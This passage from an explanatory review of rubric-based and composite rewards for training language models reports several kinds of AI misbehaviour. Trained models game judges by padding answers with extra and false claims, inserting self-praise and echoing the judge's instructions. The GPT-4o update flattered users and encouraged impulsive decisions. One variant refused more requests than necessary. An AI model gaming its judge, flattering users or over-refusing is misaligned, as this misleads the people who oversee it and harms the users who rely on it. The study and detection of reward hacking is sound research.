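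Developers can set the reward differently for different kinds of prompt, for example by using a diversity reward only for open-ended questions. But many real prompts have both open-ended and fixed parts, such as a request for an original story that includes four specified facts, so a single label for the whole prompt cannot fit both.

### Checklists written for each prompt

More recent work replaces general measurements with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt. A rubric for a question about chest pain might require the answer to recommend urgent care, ask about other symptoms and avoid giving an overconfident diagnosis. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets.

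Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this approach for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The team wanted the criteria to reflect expert knowledge, cover both good qualities and common mistakes, and make sense when judged one at a time. Each criterion had a label that set its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

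They tried two ways of turning the judge's reading into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is its mark. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10.

The explicit version is a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for missing the essential criterion by meeting lesser ones. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, with weights totalling 2.9. An answer that misses only the essential point scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that makes the essential point and avoids the pitfall, but omits the other two, gets the same score.

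Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that scored without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than criteria written for each one.

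A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps show where the improvement came from. All three rubric methods in the table use the implicit version.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
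| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the simplest judge and the best rubric. Breaking quality into criteria added a smaller but still useful gain of about four points. A rubric written without a reference answer did hardly better than a judge that was shown one.

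These results only weakly support composite rewards. The implicit version beat the explicit weighted sum, but it trains on a single score from one judge, so it is closer to a better-informed single reward than to a composite. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune, so the explicit version might have done better with a search over weights. Their baselines without rubrics were judges that gave one score, not reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, which could hide judging errors that training had exploited. The science test is more reliable evidence because its answers are known.

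### Over-optimisation against a checklist

Some of the same researchers later tested whether GPT-4o-mini was a good enough judge (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). For both medicine and science, they trained one Qwen model using GPT-4o-mini to mark the criteria and another using GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge. They kept the rubrics, weights and training settings the same for both judges. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

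The team measured exploitation among criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members judged unmet. The next table also shows how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the starting model.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
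|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini's errors about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

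Both runs combined the same criteria with the same weights, but only the run with the better judge avoided the decline. This fits the sceptics' argument that improving one signal can help more than adding others. Even the model trained with GPT-4o-mini finished above its starting point, which suggests that Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains were partly real.

Having many criteria gives little protection when one judge marks them all. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

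judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

where the bias comes from preferences such as a liking for long, flattering or self-confident answers. As with an ensemble, averaging over more criteria reduces the random error but not a bias that they all share.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect marks by cause, using GPT-5.4 to describe each failure. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that named a drug but left out the dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer omitted or only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in almost the same proportions. This is more evidence that language-model judges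 tend to share errors, and it suggests that adding a second judge would help less than its accuracy implies.

Writing better criteria might prevent some of these errors, for example by splitting a criterion with several parts into separate ones. Before training begins, *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to repair faults in rubrics that a language model writes.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of rubric criteria at each training step, so the model rarely trains against the same list twice. Over many steps, the average reward should be close to that of the full rubric, so the method probably works by making any one exploit less reliable rather than by changing the training objective. It cannot correct a bias that affects all the criteria.

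*Rubric Dropout* also gives a useful way to tell whether a policy is exploiting a judge or the judge is just generous. A judge that always gives two points too many shifts its whole score curve up by two points, but that constant shift cannot cause its scores to rise while a stronger judge's scores fall.

Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely the model was to write the same answers with and without the rubric in view:

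gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric the kind of answer it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. If the result holds more widely, developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training. But the gap depends on the model's own reading of the rubric, so it will probably not detect problems that the rubric does not mention.

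### What a checklist leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of problem even with the stronger judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred the starting model's. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria about whether particular content was present. The judges without a rubric rated it worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

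In this dataset every criterion had a positive weight, and most of the gains came from including more material. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the model adds six claims to its answer. If one claim satisfies a previously unmet criterion and the other five are false, the reward rises by 0.1, provided no criterion covers the false claims. The evidence that longer answers with more claims caused the lower ratings is only correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say, but it closely matches what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes predicts.

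The same problem affected Kim and Seo's length reward, since a longer answer has more chances to include something the reward counts. Adding criteria for accuracy and brevity should help, but each new criterion needs a judge who can assess it. A judge can check whether an answer mentions a symptom much more easily than whether everything it says about the symptom is true.

### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

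A reward for a general assistant usually has to cover safety as well as helpfulness. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained one small reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each from 0 to 1. They added the scores with equal weights and used GRPO to train Qwen models on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

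Every score improved at all three model sizes. Safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.62 to 0.82 for the 7-billion one and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the 14-billion one. Meaningfulness rose by only 0.03 or 0.04. These scores came from the same reward model used for training, and the main comparison was with the original models, so the gains mostly show that training raised the scores it was designed to raise. In a small blind test, three annotators preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model on 72% of 100 prompts and the original on 10%.

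The more relevant test compared the four scores with a single one. For the smallest model, the team trained another reward model to predict the combined score directly. With this single reward, safety rose slightly higher, to 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the model refused somewhat more requests than necessary. The team concluded that separate scores keep one goal from overshadowing the others.

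That explanation is hard to accept. The combined score already included meaningfulness with the same weight, so if both reward models were perfectly accurate, their rewards would differ only by a constant factor, and GRPO would train both policies identically. More likely, predicting four scores made the reward model more accurate, an effect Zhang and colleagues found when they trained one reward model on several kinds of label. With such small differences at one model size, chance could also explain the result.

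Separate scores make it easier to see a problem and change a weight, but they may overlap. A polite refusal can score well on both politeness and safety, which together make up half of this reward. According to the paper, training showed no sign of mode collapse, but the paper reports no measure of variety. The team also raised the sampling temperature during training to maintain variety, so any lack of collapse may not be due to the reward.

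### Adding a rule to a judge

Some open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that used verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than with either kind of reward alone. Like Kim and Seo's method, it uses question types, but its component rewards are much better. The survey also covers work that adds rubrics to mathematics rewards to penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

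*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, combines both kinds of reward on the same type of task. Its models predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. Developers can use these predictions to train other models without running the real environment. Requiring an exact match with the real response would be too strict, because some details, such as timestamps, are unpredictable.

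A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The judge's overall score is the average of these multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25. For some prompts, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The reward then combines the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1.

During training, the model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating words from the judge's instructions. The team responded with three changes. They used the program's check for part of the reward, so the judge did not control all of it. They instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct content was predictable, so praise there did not raise the score. They also removed the model's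 reasoning before the judge saw the prediction.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* credits the check with reducing reward hacking, but the three changes were used together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The check may have been the weakest of them. If the 9-to-1 ratio sets the weights for a prediction that receives both scores, a prediction that fails the check but gets full marks from the judge scores 22.5, while one that passes with an average mark of 4.4 scores only 22.3. The check can change the ranking of similar predictions, but it cannot reject a false one that the judge scores highly. Multiplying the judge's score by the check's result would reject it, but the model would then learn less from predictions that were nearly right.

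The team also tried two single rewards. In one, a judge chose whether the new model's prediction or the starting model's was closer to the real response, and the model improved slowly. In the other, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model barely improved. Both rewards were noisy and all-or-nothing, which made them weak baselines. The comparison does not show that the composite would beat the judge's five-part score used without the check.

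### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how adding a reward can go wrong in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed its system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

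OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. It trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

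OpenAI blamed the combination of this reward with other changes in the update, which affected how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a test without the new reward, so outsiders cannot confirm how much the reward contributed.

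The explanation is plausible because a new reward can dilute an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. For example, adding an unrelated reward with twice the standard deviation of the original lowers the original's correlation with the total from 1 to 0.45. OpenAI has not said how it combines its rewards, so this figure only illustrates the effect.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests looked good. The model also did well in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI says that such trials use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the evaluation partly relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would tend to score well on both the trial and the reward.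 Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI still argued that more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, and did not conclude that it should use fewer rewards. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before future releases. A constraint that kept the primary reward at its earlier level might also have helped, if that reward could still detect flattery in the new model's answers.
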